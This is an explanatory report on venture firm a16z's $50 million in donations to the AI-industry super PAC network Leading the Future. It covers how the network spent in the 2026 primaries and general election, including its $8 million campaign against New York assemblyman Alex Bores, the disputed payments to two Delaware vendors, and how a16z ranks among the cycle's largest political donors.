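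On this reading, a16z decided on the February gift when it made the pledge in 2025, so the gift was not a response to an event that winter, such as Trump's executive order or the signing of the RAISE Act. The payment still mattered, because a donor can back out of a pledge. a16z paid in full within six months, but in the autumn of 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give his second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. If the $140 million included that pledge, the network had announced $25 million that it had not received and was now unlikely to receive.

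Some later accounts say that Andreessen and Horowitz gave "$25 million each", which is correct only for the firm's two gifts combined. Transformer's tracker lists each founder at $25 million, counting his $12.5 million shares of the August 2025 and February contributions. The February gift was $25 million in total, and the two gifts came to $50 million.

### The first reactions

Bloomberg Law attributed the gift to the founders themselves, writing that the two venture capitalists had "poured $25 million" into the super PAC. It described the donation as part of the industry's campaign against a growing patchwork of state rules. Axios attributed the money to a16z "and its co-founders", which is closer to the filing, though readers could think the firm and the two men had each made a gift.

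Axios also reported that the three super PACs tied to Public First, the rival network, held less than $3 million between them at the end of March, against Leading the Future's $51.1 million. That comparison overstates the gap between the two sides because it leaves out the nonprofit Public First Action, which Carson said had more than $50 million on hand. Like Leading the Future's announced totals, his figure is hard to verify, since a nonprofit does not have to show the public its accounts to support such a claim.

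In the statement that Axios quoted, Moffatt and Vlasto said they would continue to choose candidates for their commitment to a "national regulatory framework" that created jobs and protected "users, families, and communities". They did not mention a16z. They had been more combative in their January statement, when the committee disclosed the first gift, warning lawmakers against being "distracted by demagoguery" and telling candidates who understood the stakes to expect the group's help.

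The Tech Oversight Project responded to the filing by accusing a handful of executives of trying to drown out the public. Earlier that day, it had published an open letter with 13 other organisations, including Common Cause, Friends of the Earth and several children's online safety groups. They addressed it to five House Democrats whom Leading the Future had recently endorsed: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The groups asked them to disavow the endorsement, arguing that preemption would remove state protections for children, creators and consumers and leave the Trump administration in charge of whatever rules remained. They also said the industry was trying to win through elections what it could not win in Congress.

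News reports covered the letter alongside the filing, but the letter evidently didn't use the new figures. It put Leading the Future's funding at "over $50 million", a third below the true total by then. It also loosely described the donors as Trump's allies at the top of OpenAI, Palantir and a16z. That is fair to Andreessen and Horowitz, who endorsed Trump in 2024 and gave $7 million to a group supporting him, according to Massoglia. It is less accurate for the whole network, since Lonsdale, the donor linked to Palantir, now runs an investment firm, and Conway supported Kamala Harris.

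The letter's stronger argument, which did not depend on Trump, was that Leading the Future wanted Congress to override state AI laws and was offering to help Democrats whose votes it would need. But the five members had no donation to return and could not stop the advertisements, so they could only say publicly that they did not want the group's support.

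## Where the money went in the primaries, March to August 2026

No record connects a16z's $25 million to a particular advertisement, because Leading the Future pooled it with earlier gifts and paid its affiliates from the combined money. a16z had supplied two-thirds of the committee's money, but attributing two-thirds of each advertisement's cost to it would only be a bookkeeping convention. The accounts do show how the network spent the pooled money.

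The Leading the Future network had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). In early July, Citation Needed broke the total down into $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats. The $8 million all went to one race in Manhattan, and the network had spent nothing opposing Republicans.

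### Texas, Illinois and other early contests

In Texas, the network's Republican affiliate, American Mission, concentrated on seats where the incumbent was leaving. The Texas Tribune found that the group accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related super PAC spending in the state's congressional races up to mid-March. It spent the most on Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, and paid for nearly half of all the advertising supporting him in a crowded primary.

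American Mission spent more cautiously in Tom Sell's race. It stayed out of the first round, in which Sell won 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff.

Two weeks after the Texas primary, the network suffered its only clear defeat, in Illinois. Think Big, the Democratic affiliate, spent $1.43 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman running for his old seat, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. He lost, although the network spent more on him than on any other House candidate it supported in the election cycle.

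| Candidate | Race | Network's spending | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th | $747,550 in support | Won |
| Tom Sell (R) | Texas 19th | About $579,000 in support | Won runoff |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas 8th | About $511,000 in support | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | Texas 32nd | Almost $130,000 in support | Won after the runner-up withdrew |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd | $1.43 million in support | Lost |
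| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th | $1.14 million in support | Won |
| Ben McAdams (D) | Utah 1st | $1.13 million in support | Won |
| Alex Bores (D) | New York 12th | $8.16 million in opposition | Lost |

The Texas amounts cover spending up to mid-March at the latest and the others up to 1 December, so the sums for Bean and McAdams may include some spending after their primaries. The wins for Sell, Bean and McAdams are inferred from CNBC's July count, which lists Jackson as the only candidate backed by the Leading the Future network who lost.

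Think Big also supported several sitting members of Congress. It spent $1.12 million on Ritchie Torres and almost $1 million on Joseph Morelle, both of New York. It spent about $290,000 supporting Yvette Clarke, one of the five Democrats whom advocacy groups had asked in April to disavow the network's endorsement.

These advertisements gave voters little indication of who had paid for them. American Mission promoted Gober as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Its television advertisement for Steinmann mentioned "American innovation" alongside law enforcement and the cost of living. The Texas Tribune noted that most advertisements from AI super PACs on both sides did not mention AI, at a time when polls showed most voters were sceptical of the technology and opposed to data centres near their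 homes. Fairshake had similarly said little about cryptocurrency in its advertisements.

Political scientists disagreed about what such spending buys. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin told the Tribune that the groups were electing "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them, and that new members might have little influence over which policies Congress adopted. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center thought the spending would also affect members who had received nothing, because they would notice the money and might be afraid of angering the industry. Roberts's account fits the Texas races well, while Vandewalker's depends on the industry being willing to punish someone, which it tried once in the primaries.

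The two rival networks sometimes backed the same candidate. In Oklahoma's Senate race, Transformer records $473,518 from American Mission and $808,341 from one of Public First's super PACs in support of the Republican Kevin Hern. Both sides may have found him acceptable because neither had a bill to hold him to.

### Florida

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Florida's race for governor. Jax Today (2026) reported that Leading the Future had promised $5 million to help Congressman Byron Donalds, and that its March payment to American Mission Florida, a committee then a few weeks old, was the first part of that. The committee's chairman was Bill Furst, the Sarasota County property appraiser, and its listed address was a Staples store in Tallahassee. According to WGCU (2026), the committee's only funding was $3 million from Leading the Future, and it soon spent $2 million on advertisements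 for Donalds.

Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026) reported that by 17 August a group on each side of the AI dispute had spent more than $2 million on advertising for Donalds. He won the Republican primary on 18 August, but he was already the leading candidate and had President Trump's endorsement, so his win is weak evidence about the advertising's effect. The best evidence that it had any effect is an April poll in which Donalds gained most in two regions where American Mission Florida had concentrated its spending, including a gain of 14 points around Tampa Bay.

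Donalds was also an odd choice for a network that wants Congress to override state AI laws. According to the Miami Herald, he told reporters that he disagreed with Trump about state regulation because it is "so difficult getting good policy" through Congress, although he did not want California to set the rules for everyone. The sitting governor, Ron DeSantis, had proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida, but the speaker of the state house blocked it. If Congress fails to act, Florida's governor can still sign or veto the state's AI bills. A network that expected Donalds to win had reason to be on good terms with him even if he disagreed with it about preemption.

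### New York's 12th District

In November 2025, before it had spent anything in New York, Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores, a second-term member of the state assembly, was one of several Democrats running to succeed retiring congressman Jerry Nadler in Manhattan. He had written the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes.

According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, the act requires the large AI developers it covers to publish a yearly plan for assessing and reducing their models' risks, and to disclose a serious safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. New York's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements. Bores and Gounardes had wanted fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version Governor Hochul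 signed in December 2025 lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million, close to the amounts in a similar California law, and weakened the reporting duties.

Leading the Future then said it supported the act, and Vlasto cited that support when CNBC asked whether the network opposed state laws. The network still opposed Bores because he had pushed for the stronger version. It was punishing him for a negotiating position that had already lost, which makes most sense as a warning to other legislators.

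Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores from the left in a heavily Democratic district, using his past work for Palantir, whose software the government uses in immigration enforcement. His campaign replied that his software had helped the Justice Department read large banks' loan records and had nothing to do with the immigration agency. The attack was awkward for a network whose donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Vlasto told City & State (2026) that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not Think Big. That matches the filings, but the two super PACs belong to the same network.

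During a televised debate in June, three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores, according to Fortune (2026). Think Big paid for the first, which called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. His supporters paid for the other two. In one of these, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC funded by Trump's biggest donors and built to destroy Bores.

Think Big had spent $1.95 million against Bores by early March, $4.17 million by early June, and $8.16 million by the end. It spent about half of that total in the last three weeks. By early June, Bores's allies were already outspending his opponents. Public First's Democratic super PAC had spent $3 million, You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $1.9 million, and a group called Dream NYC had spent about $580,000.

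On 23 June Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. With 94% of the scanners reporting, Lasher had 39.04% of the vote and Bores 35.01%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.79%.

Lasher's win did not give the network a vote for light regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on building data centres. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher used his victory speech to tell the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

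Rogelberg gives the highest of the commonly published totals for the race, $27 million, with $8 million spent against Bores and $19 million for him. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gives slightly less, with $8 million against and more than $18 million for. Both count every super PAC that wanted tougher AI rules, including Larsen's. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives the lowest total, $21.3 million, counting only the Leading the Future and Public First networks. Subtracting Think Big's spending from Sledge's total leaves about $13.1 million for Public First, while Politico estimates roughly $12 million.

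Just before the vote, Leading the Future's spokesperson told The New Republic that Anthropic and its allies had spent $21 million through five super PACs "to prop up" Bores. That figure is similar to Sledge's total but doesn't confirm it, because it covers only one side. It is also a couple of million dollars higher than the journalists' counts.

### Whether the attacks helped Bores

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He told Axios that "the backlash from their push elevated Bores" to within a few thousand votes of winning. Brad Carson of Public First called Bores's loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory. Even Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since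 Lasher might harm the industry more.

Calvin offered no poll for the single-digit figure. The earliest detailed polls come from March, after nearly $2 million of attacks, and they disagree badly. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* published one from each network:

| Candidate | Leading the Future's poll, March | Public First's poll, March | Result, 23 June |
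|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 11% | 20% | 35.0% |
| Micah Lasher | 6% | 19% | 39.0% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 23% | 18% | 10.8% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | 6.1% |

A third poll, for Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11%. He gained a lot of support while Think Big was attacking him. But Lasher, whom the AI industry was not attacking, gained more, whichever of the two networks' polls is used as the starting point. Both men picked up undecided voters and people leaving the weaker candidates, as usually happens when a crowded primary narrows. Lasher also had a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, which was more than Think Big spent in the race. The polls can't show how Bores would have done if Leading the Future had not attacked him.

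"Backlash" can also mean either that hearing about the attacks made voters like Bores more or that the attacks brought him money. The polls offer no direct evidence of the first, but the evidence for the second is much better. Public First said it was in the race so that candidates who supported AI safeguards wouldn't have to stand alone. A state assemblyman would probably not have attracted more than $18 million of outside advertising if the industry had not made an example of him. Leading the Future says Anthropic and its allies started the spending war, but it had named Bores as its target in November and spent $1.95 million by early March, when the pro-safety side had spent about $600,000.

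Kelsey Piper thought the strategy had failed even before the votes were in. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argued, much as Carson had, that Fairshake's method doesn't suit an issue Americans were starting to care about intensely. The polling supports only part of this. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

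Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed the talk of strategic victories. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. He has a point, because Bores lost, and a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill may remember the loss more clearly than the margin.

The network's conduct suggests it was not pleased with the result. Its election night statement did not mention Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale, and through November it did not spend against anyone else. This restraint and the money raised for Bores weakened the threat the network had copied from Fairshake. After the New York primary, a politician who wanted to regulate AI could expect that an attack might bring in even more money in their support.

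By CNBC's count on 9 July, 25 of the 28 candidates the network supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face the voters, and only Jackson had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Much of both groups' success came from backing incumbents and favourites. Leading the Future had more mixed results in its two most expensive House primaries. It spent $8.16 million to defeat Bores, but the winner had co-sponsored the same law, and it spent $1.43 million supporting Jackson, who lost.

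### The payments to two Delaware companies

The affiliates' reports name the candidate each ad concerned but rarely show who made the ad. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from 14 February, for example, lists two payments of $113,611.11 and $11,111.11 for digital advertising against Bores, both to Lantern Production Consultants LLC at a box number in Sparks, Nevada.

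According to *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC on 5 May, Think Big had paid Lantern $6.5 million, or 96.8% of its spending. American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, or 94.4% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Lantern and Summit Ridge both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and the watchdog could find no clients for them outside the network. The only companies that American Mission Florida paid were Summit Ridge and a bank.

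By late October 2026, Think Big had reported paying Lantern $21.3 million and American Mission had reported paying Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. The $38.7 million total includes some spending on the general election. Think Big's payments to Lantern exceed its independent expenditures because they also cover services such as polling, research and consulting.

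The lead committee names a16z and its other donors, but the public cannot see who ultimately received the money. A political committee must report everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge pass the super PACs' money on to the pollsters, advertising firms and consultants who do the work, and that the super PACs should list those recipients instead.

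An exception to the rule makes the case harder. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said that a committee did not have to list its media company's subcontractors, because the company was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. In later cases the FEC refused to extend the exception to companies that existed mainly to serve one campaign or to disguise a payment. In one, a Senate candidate in 1996 had paid for automated phone calls through his advertising company to avoid reporting a payment to a firm linked to the white supremacist David Duke.

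The case that Lantern and Summit Ridge have other clients looks weak. The evidence on whether they are separate from the super PACs is circumstantial. The watchdog acknowledges that public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees, and it names no subcontractor whose identity the payments hid. A new company could act as a general contractor and manage the specialists itself, though it would be unusual for a super PAC to give a company all of its polling, television, direct mail and text messaging within weeks of the company's creation.

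Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants might want to keep their names hidden to avoid publicity for opposing AI regulation, or might fear losing work from their own party if people knew they had joined a network that helps both parties. This secrecy also makes the ban on coordination harder to enforce. Illegal coordination can be detected by checking whether a campaign and a super PAC have hired the same consultant, but outsiders can't do that if the consultant's name is missing.

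Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future told Wired its methods were legal. A full FEC might have agreed, since three commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss a similar complaint. They reasoned that a committee must name a subcontractor only when the company it paid directly was "merely a conduit". The Campaign Legal Center rejects that reading and was challenging the dismissal in court. In late October 2026 the FEC still lacked the quorum to rule on the complaint against Think Big and American Mission.

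## The firm's place among political donors, May to October 2026

In May 2026, the *New York Times* found that a16z and its founders had given more to federal politics than any other known donor in the election cycle. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* puts the total at $115.5 million. The firm's two gifts to Leading the Future made up $50 million of that. Another $47.5 million went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network, and $12 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Andreessen also gave $900,000 to the Republican National Committee, which leaves about $5 million for all other recipients.

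Leading the Future and Fairshake, which help candidates in both parties, received 84% of the total, while only about a ninth went to MAGA Inc. and the Republican Party. The *Times* labels the two men Republican donors, and they did endorse Trump in 2024. But most of the other donors near the top of the list were trying to help one party win, whereas a16z was mainly paying to influence policy on two industries in which it invests.

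### How much of the money was new

a16z gave about $63 million in the 2024 election cycle, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site that summarised the *Times* report. On those figures, the firm's giving nearly doubled. But a large part of the newer total dates from 6 November 2024, the day after the previous election, when the firm gave more than $23 million to cryptocurrency super PACs.

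A count that starts two months later is much lower. Dustin Duong, a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, found that the firm and its founders had given $74 million to the main cryptocurrency and AI committees since January 2025. Subtracting the $50 million for Leading the Future leaves $24 million for cryptocurrency, about half of what the *Times* recorded for Fairshake. The other half must have been given the day after the election.

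If the $63 million does not already include that money, moving it back to the 2024 cycle would put the firm's giving at about $86 million for 2024 and $92 million for 2026. The total would then have risen only slightly, and the causes the firm funded would have changed more. From January 2025, it gave twice as much to the AI committee as to the cryptocurrency committees.

### From first place to fourth

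The firm lost its place at the top of the list. The table compares its total with those of three other large donors: George Soros, the investor who has long funded Democrats; Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; and Jeff Yass, a financier who gives mainly to Republicans.

| Donor | *New York Times*, May | *New York Times*, late August | AFP, 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z and its founders | $115.5 million | $115.3 million | Over $113 million |
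| George Soros | $102.9 million | $103.7 million | At least $102 million |
| Elon Musk | $85 million | $90.5 million | Over $365 million |
| Jeff Yass | $81.8 million | $93.8 million | $109 million |

The May figures for the other three come from the Latin Times, and the August figures come from the *Times*'s list, which RecentlyHeard reposted as *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026). That list groups Soros with his son Alex. The October figures come from an analysis by the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*.

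a16z's total barely moved after May. The small declines probably reflect differences in counting, since AFP credits the firm with $46.8 million to Fairshake where the *Times* had $47.5 million. Musk, by contrast, gave $278 million between 1 July and 21 October. Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, who own a packaging supplies company, went from $70 million in late August to more than $135 million. One Nation, a Republican nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, had given almost $138 million. That put a16z fourth in AFP's count. By the eve of the election, the *Times* had Musk at $474 million, a record for a donor who was not on the ballot, as Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I’ve done enough’*, reported. That was about four times the firm's total.

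The firm's rank also depends on who counts as one donor. AFP followed the *Times* in combining a business with its leaders, and business partners with each other. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) used figures for individuals from the research group OpenSecrets, and its list of five donors includes neither Andreessen nor Horowitz. If the AFP total were split evenly, each man's share would be about $57 million, just below the smallest amount on the list, Michael Bloomberg's $57.9 million.

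### Two-thirds of the lead committee's money

a16z was far more important to Leading the Future than to the election as a whole. By 31 March, the committee had received $75.1 million in contributions, and the firm's $50 million was 66.6% of that. Counting bank interest, as Transformer does, or adding the smaller gifts to the affiliates lowers the share only to about 66%.

The firm's share would be only 36% of the $140 million the network said it had raised by then. But that total probably includes unpaid pledges and money for the nonprofit, Build American AI. If a16z also gave to the nonprofit, its real share would be higher.

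The February gift was also the last large contribution that the lead committee disclosed before the election. Axios reported that the committee had $31.5 million at the end of June, about $400,000 more than its March balance minus its transfers to affiliates, so its income in those three months can have been only slightly more than its running costs. On 21 October, AFP still put the firm's gifts to Leading the Future at $50 million. Citation Needed, which updated its profile of the network that autumn, lists no large gift after 11 February. The newest affiliate, Building the Future, also reported no receipts up to 30 September. Any gift after 14 October would not have become public until December.

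### One venture firm, not the venture industry

In January, Leading the Future named the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway as backers alongside a16z and Brockman, NOTUS reported. Judging by the amounts given, support among technology investors was narrower than that list suggested.

| Donor | Kind of donor | Recipient | Disclosed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Venture capital firm | Leading the Future | $50 million |
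| Greg and Anna Brockman | President of OpenAI and his wife | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ron Conway | Venture investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
| Joe Lonsdale's company | Investor's company | American Mission | $250,000 |
| Perplexity | AI company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| Anthropic | AI developer | Public First Action | $20 million |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Public First's super PAC | $1 million |

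Lonsdale's company and Conway together gave $750,000, or 1.5% of what a16z gave. Sequoia Capital, which the Campaign Legal Center describes as another major investor in AI, does not appear among the network's disclosed donors. It also spent very little on lobbying in 2025. Other venture firms may well agree with a16z about regulation, since their national trade association opposed SB 1047, but they have left a16z to pay for the election campaign.

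By a rough calculation, a16z might find its $50 million gift worthwhile even if nobody else contributes. The firm manages more than $100 billion, according to Engadget. If it keeps a fifth of the profits, it would recover the gift by preventing a $250 million loss in the value of its investments, which is only a quarter of 1% of what it manages. Many of those investments have nothing to do with AI, however, and nobody knows how much a state safety law would reduce the value of the rest. Sequoia and other investors would benefit from the same weak rules without paying, so they have little reason to contribute.

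Fairshake, by contrast, had raised $106.2 million since January 2025, by Duong's count, with more than $81 million coming from Coinbase, Ripple and Uniswap, three cryptocurrency companies that a16z has backed. The firm itself supplied less than a quarter of the total. Cryptocurrency companies therefore pay most of the cost of influencing Congress on their own regulation, while in AI most of the disclosed cost has been paid by an investor in the companies that would be regulated.

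Committees from the AI and cryptocurrency industries sometimes supported the same candidate, so a16z's money could reach that candidate through both. Together, the committees spent $13.7 million supporting Barry Moore in Alabama's Republican Senate primary and $2.8 million supporting Ritchie Torres in New York.

### How the AI developers gave

The large AI developers also acted separately. OpenAI gave nothing to Leading the Future in its own name. Committees backed by Meta worked mostly on state legislative elections, according to Duong. Anthropic gave its $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit on the opposing side.

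Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action on the condition that the nonprofit not use it on elections, Sledge reported. But between April and June, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to its affiliated Democratic super PAC, which spent heavily in support of Alex Bores. Carson put the nonprofit's reserves at more than $50 million, which suggests that it had enough money from other donors to comply, but outsiders cannot check this.

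The condition on Anthropic's gift would have a limited effect even if it were strictly observed. Public First Action also pays for lobbying and policy advertising, and if Anthropic covers those costs, the nonprofit can save its unrestricted donations for campaigns. The condition still makes Anthropic's gift less direct than a16z's, because a super PAC exists to influence elections and could spend the firm's money directly on campaign advertising.

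Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave to the side that favours stronger rules, contributing more than $2 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC, according to Axios. Some OpenAI employees therefore helped fund opposition to a network that their company's president had helped to fund.

The developers' publicly known contributions to Leading the Future's campaign for federal preemption were much smaller than a16z's, but this does not mean that they wanted strict regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked the Trump administration for preemption in 2025, and they have their own lobbyists.

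### Brockman's second $25 million

a16z was not supposed to be the majority donor. Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million in total, the same as the firm. In February it told the *New York Times* that their second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. It did not arrive then or in the following quarter, as Stan recounts.

Brockman began to distance himself from the group in May, when he told an interviewer that he didn't agree with all of its spending decisions. OpenAI's staff were unhappy too, and some saw his donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, though he said he had given the money in a personal capacity. In June OpenAI published a statement that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

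Ten days after that statement, Brockman told employees in an internal message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". The message was not public until the *Times* reported it on 30 September.

Some of OpenAI's staff went further in July and promised a joint donation of more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, according to Stan. The alliance is a new super PAC that supports AI safety rules and opposes the political influence of AI billionaires. It later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had made Brockman change course. His message partly supports that account, because he wrote that he was concerned about the effect on the company and its staff. He did not say that he had changed his mind about regulation, and the words "at this time" left him free to give again.

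a16z supplied two-thirds of the committee's contributions, partly because the Brockmans withdrew. If the Brockmans had paid, they and the firm would each have supplied half.

### Whether a16z changed its position

The firm made no large new gift between February and mid-October. a16z had reportedly pledged $50 million and had already paid all of it, and it had little reason to give more while the network had money it wasn't spending. The network's committees had $34 million on hand in their last filings before the election, according to Bot Mutiny. This is a simpler explanation for the lack of a new gift than a quieter version of Brockman's decision.

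Brockman also faced pressure that a16z could more easily ignore. OpenAI sells products to the public and competes for researchers, some of whom object to its president's politics. a16z sells its services to founders and institutional investors in its funds, and it has advertised its opposition to AI regulation to both groups since 2023. Brockman's donation was personal, so OpenAI could disown it, whereas a16z had paid from the firm's own account.

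The filings show that a16z contributed what it had pledged and had not publicly pledged more, but not whether the primaries disappointed the firm or whether it intended to fund another campaign. Evidence of a change of heart would be a refusal like Brockman's or a new round of donations that a16z declined to join, and neither had appeared by mid-October.

### Do a few donors have too much influence?

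On 29 September, Campaign Legal Center, which had complained to the FEC about the network's Delaware companies, published a broader criticism, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The study counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. It lists Andreessen and Horowitz among the main donors, along with Brockman, Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The disclosed gifts in the table above total about $97 million, so the study must include donors or groups outside the two rival networks.

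The study argues that the donors have a financial interest in politics because OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and governments are about to decide how to regulate them. It says large donations help determine who can run a viable campaign, who wins a close race and which policies the winners support, and that lobbyists for the same companies continue this work after the election. The study compares these methods to those of the oil and drug industries, and concludes that ordinary voters' views on AI count for less than those of a few rich people. As an example of voters' views, it cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

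The defence of such giving rests on *Citizens United* and later decisions, which treat spending on political argument as protected speech even when the donor is rich or has an interest in the outcome. a16z has also been unusually open. It announced in 2023 that it would support candidates according to their views on technology, and the FEC reports name both the firm and its founders. The study calls the donors' campaign "an open effort". The other side also has money, and voters can hear from both.

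That last point is accurate for the primaries. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them. Leading the Future's two main affiliates spent at least $25.7 million of this, by Duong's count to 28 July, so Public First's side spent no more than about $25 million. In the Bores race, Public First's side spent about 1.6 times as much as Think Big. The study therefore goes too far in treating the AI industry as a single interest. Its $180 million figure includes money from Anthropic, which supports stronger safeguards and was paying to oppose a16z's candidates.

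But the opponents who matched a16z were also mostly rich people and companies in technology. A voter worried about a nearby data centre or losing a job to AI may not agree with either network and cannot pay for a third. Competition between donors is a weaker safeguard if some large groups of voters have no donor on their side. The problem extends beyond AI. Cameron cites an OpenSecrets finding that 1% of donors supplied 98% of donations to outside groups in this cycle. Brunet (2026), in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, found that cryptocurrency had risen among the 40 largest midterm donors since *Citizens United*, while organised labour had disappeared from the list.

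The study is less convincing about what the money achieves. It says that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought", but a favourable decision after a gift is weak evidence that the gift caused it. Engadget notes that Trump appointed Andreessen to a council of science and technology advisers in March, and that regulators dropped a lawsuit against Coinbase, in which a16z had invested, but adds that donations alone can't explain such changes. Trump's administration already favoured light regulation of both industries, and might have made the same decisions without the $12 million for MAGA Inc.

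The Campaign Legal Center proposes better disclosure, stricter rules to keep outside groups independent of candidates, and an end to unlimited spending by corporations and billionaires. Better disclosure could reveal who pays for Build American AI and Public First Action, but a16z's gifts to Leading the Future are already public. Stricter independence rules would affect how the super PACs work with campaigns, but not how much the firm may give them. Only an end to unlimited spending would have prevented a $25 million gift, and that would require the Supreme Court to reverse itself or the country to amend the Constitution.

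## The general election of November 2026

The Leading the Future network spent little after the primaries. By 26 October it had put $7.4 million into general election races, less than it had spent against Alex Bores in a single primary. Its general election spending eventually reached about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

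In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PAC networks Leading the Future and Public First had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny reports from the same analysis that 31% of Leading the Future's general election spending, or about $2.3 million of $7.4 million, had gone to competitive races, all of it to the Senate race in South Carolina. The two percentages are compatible because the 5% figure also counts Public First's spending and the $50.7 million that the two networks had already spent on primaries.

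### Why the network held back

Critics of the industry thought AI had become too unpopular to campaign for. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In a September CNN poll, more than 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against AI super PACs, commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. These voters may still vote for their usual party in November.

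Campaigns believed that attacking the technology industry would win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which advertisements attacked the industry or promised to hold it to account. By some estimates, the advertising cost $60 million. The report found that Democrats and their allies had run just two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One of the 2026 advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for having an AI super PAC's support, so the network's help could hurt the candidate who received it.

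Public anger does not fully explain why the network held back. In the same months, it launched Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who support data centres, and spent more on an outspoken supporter of data centres than on any other candidate it backed. Public First also held back, although it wants stronger AI safeguards and had less to fear from voters who distrust the industry. It spent nothing on the general election until late October, and had spent $1.1 million by the morning of 26 October.

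Molly White, who tracks the crypto and AI industries' political spending, describes a strategy that would explain the support for candidates in safe seats. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), she writes that such super PACs "back the winners". They give fairly small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the groups' success rates. This makes sense for a donor who cares about one policy, because a representative from a safe seat has the same vote on preemption as one from a marginal seat and will probably be in Congress for longer.

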